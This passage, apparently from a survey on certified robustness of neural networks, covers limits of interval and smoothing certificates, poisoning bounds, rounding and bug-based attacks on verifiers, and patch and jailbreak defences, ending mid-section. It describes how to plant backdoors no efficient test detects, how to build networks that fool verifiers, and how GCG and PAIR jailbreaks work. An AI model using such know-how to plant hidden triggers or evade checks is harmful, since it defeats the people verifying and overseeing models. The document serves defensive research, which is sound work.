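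Interval bounds have stricter limits. Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, considered points spaced 2 apart on a line, with alternating labels. A network with one hidden layer can classify any number of them robustly. But at a radius of 0.5, no such network has interval proofs for nine or more points, however many neurons it has. This is because the score must turn at every point, and each turn adds neurons that widen the interval bounds at other points.

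Mirman and colleagues show that, even for just three points, no single network of any depth can be proved robust by interval analysis at every radius below 1, the radius at which the regions around neighbouring points would touch. This is consistent with an earlier theorem that networks with tight interval bounds can approximate any continuous function, because that theorem allows a different network for each level of precision. Mirman and colleagues offer their results as an explanation for the low accuracy of certified networks on CIFAR-10. That explanation goes further than the three-point theorem, because images from different classes are usually much further apart than the radii researchers certify.

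### Smoothing in high dimensions

Randomized smoothing scales to large networks, but its certificates are mostly for the l2 norm. For an image of d numbers, an l2 radius of r covers l-infinity changes of only up to r/√d:

| Test set | Numbers per image, d | l2 radius | l-infinity radius | l2 radius needed for a larger target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 0.5 | 2.3/255 | 1.74 for 8/255 |
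| ImageNet | 150,528 | 1.0 | 0.66/255 | 6.1 for 4/255 |

With 100,000 noisy copies, the certified radius can be at most 3.8σ, where σ is the noise level. Certifying a radius of 6.1 on ImageNet would therefore require σ of at least 1.6, which is more than the range of pixel values from black to white. Sun and colleagues choose the noise level separately for each image, but the same limit applies.

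Three groups showed in 2020 that changing the kind of noise cannot help much for the l-infinity norm. A simple version of the argument covers any noise that acts independently on each number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The attacker raises every number by ε. The base classifier averages all the numbers in the noisy image and returns A if the result is less than ε/2 above the clean image's average, and B otherwise. Averaging reduces the noise's standard deviation to σ/√d, so if ε = 4σ/√d, the cutoff is two standard deviations from the clean average. Chebyshev's inequality, which holds for every distribution, then gives A at least 75% of the vote before the attack and at most 25% after it.

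A defender who knows only that A won 75% of the vote cannot rule out this base classifier, and so cannot certify an l-infinity radius of 4σ/√d. With σ = 0.5, this radius is 9.2 brightness levels on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on ImageNet. A larger majority raises the limit, but it still shrinks in proportion to 1/√d.

Avrim Blum and colleagues proved that any noise distribution that protects every possible base classifier within an l-infinity radius ε must have a variance that grows in proportion to dε² in almost every pixel, where d is the input dimension. Aounon Kumar and colleagues found that when noise is drawn independently for each input coordinate, the certifiable l-infinity radius shrinks at least as fast as 1/√d, the rate for ordinary Gaussian noise. Greg Yang and colleagues found the same rate for every certificate that uses only vote shares.

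These results do not imply that l-infinity radii must vanish as image resolution increases, because the extra pixels also let a classifier tolerate more noise. Doubling an image's height and width doubles √d, but if the classifier can then tolerate twice the noise, the l-infinity radius stays the same. The radius shrinks only to the extent that the tolerable noise grows more slowly than √d.

A certificate can also avoid these limits by using more information about the base classifier than its votes. The base classifier in the proof averages the whole image and has a sharp cutoff at the worst place for the certificate. A bound on how quickly the base classifier's output can change would rule out this example. Deterministic verifiers do not use votes, so the theorems do not apply to them.

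### When the true label changes

A larger certified radius is better only while every input within it has the same true label. If two images of different classes are a distance D apart, a classifier that labels both correctly cannot have certified radii around them that add up to more than D. Otherwise the two balls would overlap, and the classifier would have to give any input in the overlap two different labels.

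When pixel values lie between 0 and 1, an l-infinity change of 0.5 can turn any image into the same uniform grey. A classifier must therefore give every image certified at that radius the same label as the grey image. On a test set split evenly among ten classes, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 cannot exceed 10%.

At smaller radii, the difficulty is that two changes of the same size can differ in whether they alter an image's meaning. Suppose that turning nine black pixels white closes the top of a handwritten 4 and makes it a 9. The l2 length of this change is √9 = 3. A faint haze that brightens all 784 pixels by 27 levels out of 255 also has a length of about 3, but leaves the digit easy to read. A ball of radius 3 around the original image contains both altered images, so a classifier certified to answer "4" throughout that ball must misclassify the 9.

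Florian Tramèr and colleagues demonstrated this conflict in 2020 by making small changes to handwritten digits that altered the label people gave them. The changes stayed within the distance at which robust classifiers, including certified ones, kept their original predictions. Defences against ordinary adversarial examples made the classifiers worse on these inputs. If an attacker can change the true label of 40 out of 100 test images within the certified radius, a classifier with 100% certified accuracy will misclassify all 40, while a less stable classifier might get some right.

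For the same reason, a small certified radius isn't always a weakness. Cullen and colleagues point out that the nearest input with a different prediction may lie across a real boundary between classes, in which case the prediction should change.

The conflict comes from the choice of threat model and applies to every method of proof. A defender can avoid it by certifying only radii too small to change the label, or by replacing the norm ball with a set of changes that preserve meaning, such as uniform shifts in brightness. The second option requires a mathematical description of which changes preserve meaning, and nobody has a complete one for photographs.

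### The lethal dose of poison

The main proposed limit for poisoning is the lethal dose conjecture, which Wang, Levine and Feizi put forward in 2022. They conjectured that if the best possible learner needs n clean examples to predict accurately, the largest number of poisoned examples that any defence can tolerate in a training set of N examples is proportional to N/n.

Partition voting already achieves that rate. With N/n parts of n examples each, it tolerates changes up to about half the number of parts. If a learner needs 500 examples, a training set of 50,000 makes 100 parts and the vote tolerates up to about 50 changes. If the learner needs 5,000, there are only ten parts and the limit is about five changes.

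It remains to show that no defence can do much better. The idea is to find two tasks that require different answers but whose data differ in only one example out of n. A learner then needs about n examples before it is likely to see any difference between the tasks. In a training set of N examples, an attacker who alters about N/n of them can make data from the first task look like data from the second, and no defence can then tell which task produced it.

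Wang, Levine and Feizi proved the conjecture for several simple tasks, including pure memorization. That task has k possible inputs with unrelated labels, so a learner has to see an input to know its label, and the number of examples needed is proportional to k. An evenly spread training set of N examples contains N/k copies of each input, so an attacker can force a tie on an input by inserting N/k copies of it with a wrong label.

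The memorization case shows why tasks with few examples per class are so vulnerable to poisoning. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, 5,000 in each class. A face-recognition dataset of the same size might have five photographs each of 10,000 people. If a learner can recognize a person only from that person's photographs, an attacker who inserts five pictures of one person under another name gives the learner as many examples with the false name as with the true one. The other 49,995 photographs don't help, and neither does adding photographs of more people.

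The simple form of the conjecture doesn't fit tasks with very noisy labels. Suppose the labels for one kind of input are right only 55% of the time. A learner needs roughly 400 examples to identify the more common label reliably, so with 50,000 examples N/n is 125. But a majority vote over all 50,000 would split about 27,500 to 22,500, so an attacker would have to change about 2,500 labels to produce a tie. The conjectured rate also assumes an attacker who can alter examples freely. An attacker who can change only labels may need to alter far more examples, as the results of Mohgaonkar and colleagues for heavily regularized models suggest.

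If the conjecture is right, better voting rules can improve the certificates only by a constant factor, and larger gains will have to come from learners that need less data. Wang, Levine and Feizi report that changing the data augmentation used to train the individual models doubled the certified robustness of partition voting on CIFAR-10 and tripled it on traffic signs. Using features learned from other data also reduces the amount of training data needed, but the defender then has to trust that other data.

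### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

A malicious supplier of a trained model is a stronger attacker than someone who corrupts a few training examples, because the supplier controls the whole training process. In 2022 Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir proved that such a supplier can plant backdoors that no efficient test can detect, if certain cryptographic problems are hard.

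Their first construction works with any model and uses a digital signature scheme, in which only the holder of a secret key can sign a message but anyone can check the signature. The supplier adds a component that reads part of the input as a message and another part as its signature, and changes the model's answer if the signature is valid. To give an input a valid signature, the supplier only needs to make small changes, such as adjusting the least significant digits of its numbers. A tester who can only query the model would have to forge a signature to find any input on which it differs from the clean version. Someone who could read the model's code would see the signature check.

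The second construction hides the backdoor even from a tester who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to certain simple networks whose first-layer weights are random and stay fixed during training. The supplier draws these weights from a distribution that looks like Gaussian noise but contains a secret direction, and moving an input slightly in that direction changes the prediction. To detect the backdoor, a tester would have to distinguish this distribution from Gaussian noise.

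This limits verifiers too. In exact arithmetic, a sound verifier never certifies a backdoored network at an input where a permitted change would activate the backdoor. But an efficient verifier is itself an efficient test, so its results must be almost the same on an honest network from the same training procedure. It will therefore almost always fail to certify the honest network at that input, even if the network is robust there.

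The theorems depend on unproven assumptions:

| Construction | Hidden from | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Signature check, any model | Testers who can only query the model | A secure digital signature scheme exists |
| Random features built from waves | Testers with the weights and training data | Continuous learning with errors is hard |
| Network with one layer of random ReLUs | Testers with the weights and training data | A form of sparse principal component analysis is hard |

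Continuous learning with errors is the problem of detecting a secret direction along which random points gather in evenly spaced layers. It is hard if certain well-studied problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard. In sparse principal component analysis, the secret direction involves only a few coordinates, and the points vary more along it than along others. A fast algorithm for either problem would invalidate the construction based on it. The signature result is less fragile because the supplier could replace a broken signature scheme with another.

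A buyer may be able to neutralize a backdoor without detecting it. Goldwasser and colleagues discuss adding noise to the input when the model is in use. With randomized smoothing, the certificate for the vote holds even if the base classifier is backdoored, so a trigger smaller than the certified radius cannot change the result. The buyer must add the noise and count the votes independently of the supplier. The theorem also does not apply to a network that comes with its own robustness proof, because it does not prevent a supplier from building networks that are easy to certify.

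In 2024 Goldwasser, Jonathan Shafer, Neekon Vafa and Vaikuntanathan proved that some backdoors can be removed using only queries to the model. For example, suppose the true function f is linear, so that f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r) for any r, and the supplier's model is wrong on 1% of inputs, including the input x that the buyer cares about. The buyer picks r at random, queries the model at x + r and at r, and subtracts the second answer from the first. If both queries look like random inputs, each answer has a 1% chance of being wrong, so the result is right at least 98% of the time. Repeating this with new values of r makes a mistake very unlikely.

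The proofs cover true functions that are close to linear or polynomial, and others that a few Fourier components largely determine. The method relies on a known structure in the correct answers, which the supplier cannot alter. Nobody has found a comparable structure in the labels of photographs or text.

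## Attacks on certified models and on the programs that verify them

A certificate depends on assumptions that its proof doesn't check: that the network computes with exact numbers, that the verifier's code has no errors, and that the attacker stays within the threat model. Researchers have violated each of these assumptions to defeat certified systems, usually without finding a mistake in the mathematics.

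### Rounding

Computers store most numbers to a fixed precision and round after each operation. The common double-precision format keeps 53 binary digits, so the next number it can hold after 2⁵³ is 2⁵³ + 2. Calculating 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ from left to right therefore gives 0, because the first addition rounds back to 2⁵³, while doing the subtraction first gives the correct answer, 1. The order in which a network adds its numbers depends on the processor and the software library, so the same weights can produce slightly different scores on two machines.

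Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, used floating-point rounding errors to produce false certificates. They tested MIPVerify, the complete verifier of Tjeng and colleagues, on small classifiers for MNIST and CIFAR-10. They adjusted the brightness of each test image until MIPVerify calculated only a tiny margin for the correct label at the worst point in the norm ball, so that rounding errors could exceed the margin. They tested 32 images from each dataset with five standard ways of computing the network's convolutions. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an adversarial example that MIPVerify had ruled out. The fastest of the five methods, which also has the largest rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82.

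CROWN, the incomplete verifier based on linear bounds, did better on the same network. It certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the adjusted ones, because its bounds were too loose to certify an image so close to the limit. However, the loose bounds prevented false certificates only by accident, and Jia and Rinard could make CROWN issue them too when they chose the network's weights themselves.

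An attacker who supplies the network can do much more. In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) built networks whose true robustness differed radically from what MIPVerify computed. They also showed how to give any network a backdoor that the verifier missed completely. Tiny random changes to the weights stopped this attack, but Zombori and colleagues expected others to be possible.

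Their attack exploited rounding errors inside the verifier's optimisation solver. Careful bound-propagation programs guard against such errors by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up, but Szász and colleagues showed in 2025 that this precaution isn't enough. If such a verifier evaluates the sum above by subtracting first, it gets the interval [1, 1], which contains the true answer, so its proof about the ideal network is correct. But a deployed network that adds the numbers from left to right gets 0, which is outside the interval.

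Szász and colleagues used this gap to build networks whose predictions change only under a particular order or precision of arithmetic. The ideal network never shows the malicious behaviour, so a correct proof about it does not reveal that behaviour. All the well-known verifiers they tested were vulnerable. They also argue that bounding every result a real machine might produce takes far more computation than bounding the ideal result.

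### How much rounding matters for ordinary networks

A malicious supplier can make rounding errors large, but an honest one has no reason to. Murray compared the two situations using a Lipschitz certifier by Tobler and colleagues, which calculates in exact fractions and has a machine-checked proof of correctness. The proof assumes that the network also runs in exact arithmetic.

Murray first searched for any false certificates and found some for each of three image classifiers, at l2 radii between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. No practical threat model involves changes that small. Murray then searched at the radii for which the classifiers were designed, from 0.141 to 0.3, using ordinary test images and altered versions with ordinary brightness levels, and found no false certificates.

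The result changed when Murray altered the weights so that the networks carried very large internal values, which cancel in exact arithmetic but leave rounding errors about a million times larger than before. The digit classifier's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of the 10,000 test images, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For similarly altered classifiers of clothing and CIFAR-10 images, at least 2.5% and 7.9% of the certificates, respectively, were false. The certifier could not detect the alteration because it analyzes networks in exact arithmetic, in which the altered networks are nearly the same as the originals.

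Rounding is therefore mainly a problem for someone who relies on a certificate to accept a network from an untrusted source. If the owner trained the network, a search that finds nothing is reassuring but doesn't restore the guarantee.

### Proofs for the arithmetic that runs

Jia and Rinard warn that verifying a slightly larger radius than needed does not guarantee robustness, because the model's weights determine how far floating-point errors can grow. A sound method has to bound those errors.

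Some verifiers do include rounding in their bounds. Kaulen and colleagues reproduce a description in which PyRAT's developers say that it maintains floating-point soundness. But Szász and colleagues showed that an error bound for one way of running the network may not hold for another. Jia and Rinard had already suggested that developers of such verifiers state which implementations their results cover. A user who then changes the library or moves to a lower-precision chip would need a new proof.

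Murray's own method adds an allowance for rounding to the usual Lipschitz test. It certifies an input if, for every rival label,

margin > L·ε + rounding allowance

Here L limits how fast the margin can change, and the allowance must cover the network's rounding errors at every input in the ball, not just at its centre. Suppose the margin is 0.9 and L·ε is 0.8. With an allowance of 0.00001, the input is still certified. If someone alters the weights so that the allowance grows a million times, to 10, while L stays the same, the input loses its certificate. A larger L cannot replace the allowance, because rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close two inputs are.

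In Murray's tests, the method rejected every certificate that a counterexample had refuted, and it took milliseconds per input. It certified only slightly fewer images than the exact-arithmetic test, except on CIFAR-10, where the loss was larger. Measuring a high-precision run of the network before deployment recovered most of that loss. ERAN was the only other public verifier Murray knew of that handles rounding for networks of this size. It lost nearly all its certificates on four of five image classifiers in the 32-bit format because its allowance for rounding was too large.

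The proof covers only networks of fully connected layers with activation functions that introduce no rounding, such as ReLUs, and it assumes that the machine rounds the result of each operation to the nearest number it can represent. Murray checked the theory in Rocq, a proof assistant, but the program that issues the certificates is a separate Python implementation that nobody has formally verified.

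Fixed-point arithmetic avoids much of this problem. If every weight is a multiple of one fixed step and every neuron's value is a multiple of another, the network is effectively adding whole numbers. The sums are then the same in any order, as long as they don't exceed the largest number the format can hold, so the verifier and the deployed network can compute exactly the same values. Jia and Rinard recommend this approach, called quantization, and cite networks with two-valued weights as an extreme case for which sound and complete verification already existed. They also noted in 2020 that researchers had done much less work on training robust networks of this kind.

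### Errors in the verifier's code

A verifier is a large program and can contain ordinary bugs. If it reports a false counterexample, running the network on that input exposes the error. A false proof is harder to catch, because refuting it requires a real counterexample, which may be very difficult to find.

In the 2023 verifier competition, Marabou reported proving every instance in a benchmark of vision transformers, and no other tool could refute any of those results. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

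Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), who include a leader of the α,β-CROWN team, built *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers for such errors. They trained 26 small networks to give a wrong answer at chosen points within the norm ball and to resist attacks everywhere else. They gave the wrong label only a small lead at each planted point, since a large lead would have helped an attack find it. In the two networks they examined, the planted points were on average less than a thousandth away from correctly classified inputs. They kept only the points that strong attacks failed to find, which left 206. Any verifier that claims to have proved robustness on an instance containing one of these points is wrong. They also included instances without a planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume that every property was false.

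The test exposed errors in three established verifiers. In one of their two main search modes, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each gave false proofs for all ten planted instances in two networks that average small patches of the input. Both programs computed bounds with the same software library, which treated neighbouring patches as exactly side by side, though in these networks they weren't. The developers fixed the error after Zhou and colleagues reported it. The 2023 version of Marabou gave false proofs for 29 of 30 planted instances in two vision transformers and one network with a smooth activation function. Marabou's developers suspected its interaction with a commercial solver but didn't find the exact cause.

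The usual practice of comparing tools can fail when the tools share a library. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which share one, agreed on all ten false proofs, so someone who checked one against the other would have become more confident in a wrong answer.

PyRAT and the 2024 version of Marabou gave no false results, although neither could process the vision transformers. Passing the test doesn't prove that a verifier is sound, because the networks take inputs of only 10 to 75 numbers and contain few types of layer, and a program that always answered "unknown" would also pass.

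### Wrong answers in the 2026 competition

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* includes a version of SoundnessBench with 60 instances. It also includes 100 networks that encode 3-SAT formulas, half of them satisfiable, so that the organizers knew every right answer in advance. Eight of the 13 tools received at least one penalty in the regular track:

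| Tool | Penalties on SoundnessBench | Penalties on 3-SAT networks | Penalties in the whole regular track |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agate | – | 42 | 955 |
| NeuralSAT | 8 | 0 | 94 |
| nnenum | – | 0 | 58 |
| SuperSimple | 0 | 14 | 14 |
| ACT | – | 0 | 10 |
| SobolBox | – | 0 | 2 |
| CORA | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A dash means that the results list no entry for the tool.

The organizers gave these penalties both for false proofs and for reporting a violation without a valid counterexample. The second kind probably makes up most of Agate's total. Its developer describes it as an early version, and it never produced a counterexample that the organizers accepted. Five tools had no penalties, including PyRAT and Vibecheck, a new verifier that its developers call "vibe-coded", meaning that an AI model wrote the code.

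One result resembles the events of 2023. ACT, a tool from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200 vision-transformer instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 123. No tool found a counterexample to any of them, so ACT received full marks. Its proofs may well be correct, but the lack of counterexamples is weak evidence because the benchmark's designers had removed every image for which an attack succeeded. The competition had no other way to check the proofs.

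The organizers also tightened their rules on rounding. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a small tolerance, so a proof and a counterexample could both be right about slightly different problems. In 2026 a counterexample could overturn another tool's proof only if it violated the property with no tolerance when the organizers ran the network in a fixed software environment. A counterexample whose output fell just short of a violation still earned points but no longer counted against other tools.

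A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a small, separate program can check it. A user would then need to trust only the checker. Zhou and colleagues note that existing proof-producing methods work only with particular verifiers, and the competition's organizers describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal. *Automated Verification of Soundness of DNN Certifiers* (2025) addresses an earlier stage, with a method that automatically checks whether a verifier's mathematical rules are sound for networks of any design, though programmers can still implement sound rules incorrectly.

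### Changes outside the threat model

An attacker can also make a change that the certificate doesn't cover. In *Breaking certified defenses* (2020), Ghiasi and colleagues made large but inconspicuous changes to images, similar to soft shadows or shifts in colour. Certified classifiers gave the altered images the wrong label and certified that label with a large radius. The researchers tested the attack on both randomized smoothing and networks trained with interval and linear bounds.

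Norms are a poor measure of how visible such changes are. Brightening an ImageNet photograph by 10 levels out of 255 looks like a slight exposure change. But because it alters all 150,528 pixel values, its l2 norm is about 15 when those values are scaled to between 0 and 1, while the certified radii for such photographs are mostly around 1. An attacker who can make changes of this size can move an image far outside its certified ball and well into a region where the classifier consistently gives another label.

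Ghiasi and colleagues call these certificates "spoofed" but say that the attack doesn't invalidate them. Each certificate correctly shows that the wrong label is stable.

An evasion certificate applies to a fixed network, regardless of how it was trained, but poisoned training data can produce a network with smaller certified radii. In *How Robust are Randomized Smoothing based Defenses to Data Poisoning?* (2020), Mehra and colleagues made barely visible changes to training images while keeping the labels correct. On MNIST and CIFAR-10, this cut the average certified radius of a chosen class by more than 30%. The attack worked against several training methods designed for smoothing, and the same poisoned images also affected networks of other designs.

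All the certificates remained true after this attack. If the radius for an image falls from 0.6 to 0.4, the smoothed classifier still keeps its label for changes up to 0.4, and the defender can see the smaller radius. But without a clean dataset to train a comparison model on, the defender may attribute it to a difficult class. A later evasion attack of length 0.5, which the original certificate would have ruled out, might now succeed. A joint guarantee such as Rose and Oprea's covers changes to the training data and the test input together, though so far only for small changes and simple tasks.

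### What a certificate reveals about an attack

Cullen and colleagues argue that even a certificate that is correct within its threat model gives less security than people suppose, mainly because an adversarial example can have a certificate too. A certificate alone therefore doesn't show whether an input has been attacked.

A certificate is still useful when the received input x′ may already have been attacked. If x′ has a certified radius r and the attacker could move the clean input x by at most r, then x lies in the ball of radius r around x′, and the certificate proves that f(x) = f(x′). So even if there was an attack, it did not change the prediction. The same argument applies to a dataset that may already contain poison.

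Cullen and colleagues accept this point for an attacker with a known limit. They add, correctly, that the prediction may still be wrong, but the classifier would then have made the same mistake without the attack. Their broader statement, that the only reliable information from a certification method is the absence of a certificate, is too strong when the limit is known.

A defender who knows that attackers can move an input by at most ε can choose to act only on predictions certified at radius ε. Each of these predictions is the same as the one the clean input would have received. However, an attacker can stop the system from acting on an input by pushing it towards a decision boundary until it loses its certificate. For smoothing and Lipschitz certificates, moving an input by ε reduces its certified radius by at most ε, so a clean input needs a radius of 2ε to guarantee that it stays certified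 at ε under attack. Denoised smoothing certifies 57.0% of CIFAR-10 at a radius of 0.5. Sampling errors aside, a system using this policy with ε = 0.25 would still act correctly on those images after any attack of length up to 0.25.

Cullen and colleagues' argument is much stronger when nobody knows the attacker's limit. Suppose the input is a single number, and the classifier outputs "stop" below 0 and "speed limit" above it. The clean input is −1, with a certified radius of 1. An attacker who can move the input by at most 0.5 can't change the output. An attacker without a limit can move the input to 3, where the classifier outputs "speed limit" with a certified radius of 3, larger than the radius for the correct output.

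The defender can still conclude from a certificate of radius r that either the prediction is the same as for the clean input or the attacker moved the input by at least r. This is useful only if something else rules out changes that large. Someone who uploads an image to a website can usually change every pixel, so the website's owner has no such limit.

The images of Ghiasi and colleagues show that people can miss changes much larger than the usual certified radii. Human inspection therefore can't be relied on to catch every change too large for the certificate to cover.

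The size of the radius also doesn't reliably show whether an input was attacked. Many attacks stop just past a decision boundary, which may leave the attacked input with a small radius, but Cullen and colleagues point out that no theory supports this as a rule, and an attacker can aim for a large radius. A missing certificate is ambiguous too, since many clean inputs lack one.

### Whether certificates help attackers

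Cullen and colleagues also claim that certificates can make a system less secure by guiding attacks. An attacker who knows the certified region can skip it, because it contains no adversarial examples. An earlier paper from the same group, *Et Tu Certifications* (2023), introduced an attack that uses this information. The attack found the smallest adversarial example 74% more often than comparable attacks and reduced the median size of the changes to the input by more than 10%.

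These adversarial examples lie outside the certified radius, so the attack doesn't break any guarantee. It helps an attacker who wants the smallest possible change, for instance to avoid detection, but is of little use to one who can make changes of any size.

Cullen and colleagues recommend that only trusted people have access to certificates. This would hinder an outsider who can send the system only a limited number of inputs, but it would not stop the attacker assumed in most work on certification, who knows the whole model and can compute the certificates.

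They consider the objection that partial protection is better than none, and they agree that a certificate can improve security. But they also expect the word "guarantee" to lead some owners to neglect other defences, which they call security theatre. They don't test this prediction. It would apply most to owners who think a certified radius covers all attacks, when it covers one norm, one size of change and one set of weights.

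## Certifying against patches, transformations and adversarial prompts

A norm ball poorly describes the change made by a sticker on a road sign, a tilted camera or a reworded request. Researchers can still certify a model against such changes if they can describe exactly every change the attacker may make and bound the model's behaviour over all of them. They can do both for stickers and rotations, but they usually lack the description for language models, because nobody can list every way to word a harmful request.

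### Patches of known size

In a patch attack, the attacker can change every pixel inside one small square, placed anywhere in the image. The change can be very large in the l2 norm, but it affects only a small part of the image. Levine and Feizi used this fact in 2020 in a method called derandomized smoothing. Their base classifier predicts a label from one narrow vertical band of the image at a time, and each prediction counts as a vote. An image 32 pixels wide has 32 bands of four columns, counting those that wrap around the edge, and a patch five pixels wide overlaps at most eight of them. The attacker can therefore switch at most eight votes, so the winning label cannot change if it leads by more than 16. The certificate is deterministic because the defender counts all 32 votes instead of sampling them. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of test images against every patch of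 five by five pixels, with a clean accuracy of 83.8%.

PatchCleanser, which Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal published in 2022, works with any image classifier. The defender chooses a set of masks so that at least one completely covers any patch of the stated size. To certify an image, the defender blanks out each pair of masked areas in turn and checks that the classifier gives the correct label every time. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs to check.

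In use, PatchCleanser first tries each mask alone. If all the answers agree, they must be correct, because one of the masks hides the patch. If they disagree, the system tests each minority answer by adding every second mask in turn. A wrong answer fails this test, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the correct label. A correct answer passes, because its first mask already hides the patch and the certificate covers that mask combined with any second mask. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser certified 62.1% of images against a square patch covering 2% of the pixels, with a clean accuracy of 83.9%. The guarantee does not cover a sticker larger than the assumed patch size, or a second sticker elsewhere on the sign.

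### Rotation, scaling and brightness

Rotating a photograph by a few degrees changes almost every pixel, so the rotated image lies far outside any norm ball that researchers can certify. But the rotated images depend on only one number, the angle. DeepG, which Balunović, Baader and colleagues published in 2019, treats each pixel's value as a function of the angle and bounds it above and below with straight lines. It fits the lines to a sample of angles, then moves them apart to cover the angles in between. A verifier based on linear bounds can carry these lines through the network. The lines are loose over a wide range of angles, so the user splits the range into small pieces and certifies each one.

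TSS, a 2021 system by Linyi Li, Maurice Weber and colleagues, applies randomized smoothing to the transformation itself. To certify changes in brightness, for example, it brightens or darkens the whole image by random amounts and takes a vote among the classifier's predictions. If the random shifts have a standard deviation of 20 levels and the correct label wins 90% of the vote, the smoothing theorem guarantees that label for every uniform shift of up to about 26 levels. Adding noise to individual pixels could certify only much smaller shifts, because even a slight uniform shift has a large l2 length.

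The argument works because two brightness changes in a row equal a single brightness change, except where pixels reach pure black or white. Rotations of a digital image don't combine exactly, because each one has to estimate values between pixels. Turning an image by 10 degrees twice gives a slightly different result from turning it by 20 degrees once. For rotation and scaling, TSS therefore samples many angles or sizes and bounds the l2 distance from any permitted image to the nearest sampled one. It then checks that an ordinary smoothing certificate at every sample covers that distance. This method certified 30.4% of ImageNet images against all rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction.

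### Distances between features and real edits

Malware and network traffic have no natural equivalent of a small change to a photograph. Changes to program files can be measured by edit distance, the number of bytes an attacker inserts, deletes or replaces. In 2023 Huang and colleagues certified malware detectors against such edits with a method called RS-Del, which repeatedly deletes most of a file's bytes at random, runs the detector on what remains, and takes a majority vote of the results. If the method deletes each byte with probability 0.995, then 128 edited bytes all disappear from about 53% of the copies, so a verdict that gets more than about 97% of the vote on the original file keeps its majority after the edits. RS-Del reached a certified accuracy of 91% at an edit distance of 128 bytes.

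Many of the edits this certificate covers would break the program, so no attacker would make them. But an attacker can often append thousands of unused bytes to a file without affecting how it runs, and the certificate doesn't cover that.

Network detectors have a similar problem. They usually classify a connection from a list of features, such as its port, packet counts and timings, and a remote attacker controls only some of these. Li (2026), in *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, added noise only to the features that an attacker can set directly. On a dataset with 14 such features, this reduced abstentions to 8%, from 68% with noise on every feature. Most of the improvement came from matching the noise in training to the noise in certification. The method's advantage over a detector trained with noise on every feature was 4 to 19 percentage points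 on that dataset.

The certificate still describes a ball around a list of numbers. Some points in the ball correspond to no possible traffic, which only makes the guarantee stricter than necessary. More seriously, easy edits can fall outside the ball. A flag in a packet header is either 0 or 1, so switching one moves the features by a distance of 1. The median certified radii in Li's tests were between about 0.45 and 0.96, so a typical certificate does not cover a single switched flag. An attacker who sends extra packets also changes the connection's overall data rate, but the proof holds that feature fixed because the attacker can't set it directly.

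### Random changes to a prompt

Developers train language models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around this training. Some jailbreaks use ordinary language, such as a role-playing story, while others append a string of apparent nonsense to the request. The best-known method for finding such strings, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), replaces pieces of the string until the model complies.

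Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) found in *SmoothLLM* that small random changes disable most of these suffixes. GCG succeeded in 98% of attempts against Vicuna and 51% against Llama 2, both open models, but replacing 10% of the suffix's characters at random cut its success rate to below 1%. SmoothLLM therefore makes several copies of each prompt, changes some characters at random in each copy, and runs the model on all of them. A judge labels each response as harmful or harmless, and the system returns a response that has the majority label.

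The guarantee assumes that a suffix is "k-unstable", meaning that the jailbreak fails if at least k of its characters change and works otherwise. One can calculate the chance α that the random changes disable the attack in any one copy from k and the lengths of the prompt and suffix. The defence succeeds if the attack is disabled in at least half of the copies. With α = 0.8 and ten copies, the probability of success is 99.4%.

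Ordinary randomized smoothing proves a limit on how far any permitted attack could shift the vote. Robey and colleagues instead assume that the attack has a particular weakness and calculate how often their defence would exploit it. Their formula gives no guarantee against a jailbreak without that weakness. Jailbreaks in ordinary language are the most likely to lack it, since a sentence with a few typing errors usually keeps its meaning. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewriting the request, still succeeded about half as often against SmoothLLM as against the undefended Vicuna and GPT-4.

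Kumarappan and Mehrotra (2025), in *Towards Realistic Guarantees*, tested the assumption directly and found that it rarely holds. As more characters change, an attack's success rate falls along a curve instead of dropping suddenly to zero. In one of their fits for Llama 2, the curve levels off at about 4%, so on that estimate no number of changed characters would stop every attack. Their revised assumption allows a jailbreak to survive with probability at most ε after k or more changes. The chance of disabling it in one copy is then at least

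α ≥ (1 − ε) × P(at least k of the suffix's characters change)

In the worked example, the prompt has 240 characters, 100 of them in the suffix, and the defence changes 24 characters at random. The example sets ε to 5%, and measurements on Llama 2 give k = 6. The probability that at least six of the 24 changes fall in the suffix is 0.978, so α is at least 0.93. With ten copies, the formula gives the defence a chance of success above 99.99%.

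That figure is too optimistic. The assumption concerns a single suffix, but Kumarappan and Mehrotra estimate ε from the average success rate over many attack prompts. A 5% average could mean that every suffix survives 5% of the time, in which case voting helps a great deal. It could also mean that one suffix in 20 always survives. An attacker would look for such a suffix, and making more copies would not stop it. Kumarappan and Mehrotra also assume that the attacker doesn't adapt to the defence. Their probability is therefore a forecast for attacks like those in the sample, not a bound on all attacks.

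### Erasing the attacker's additions

In *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) proved a guarantee that needs no assumption about fragility. Their method, erase-and-check, uses a safety filter that labels prompts as harmful or safe. It runs the filter on the whole prompt, then on the prompt without its last token (a word or part of a word), without its last two, and so on up to d tokens. It rejects the prompt if the filter labels any version harmful.

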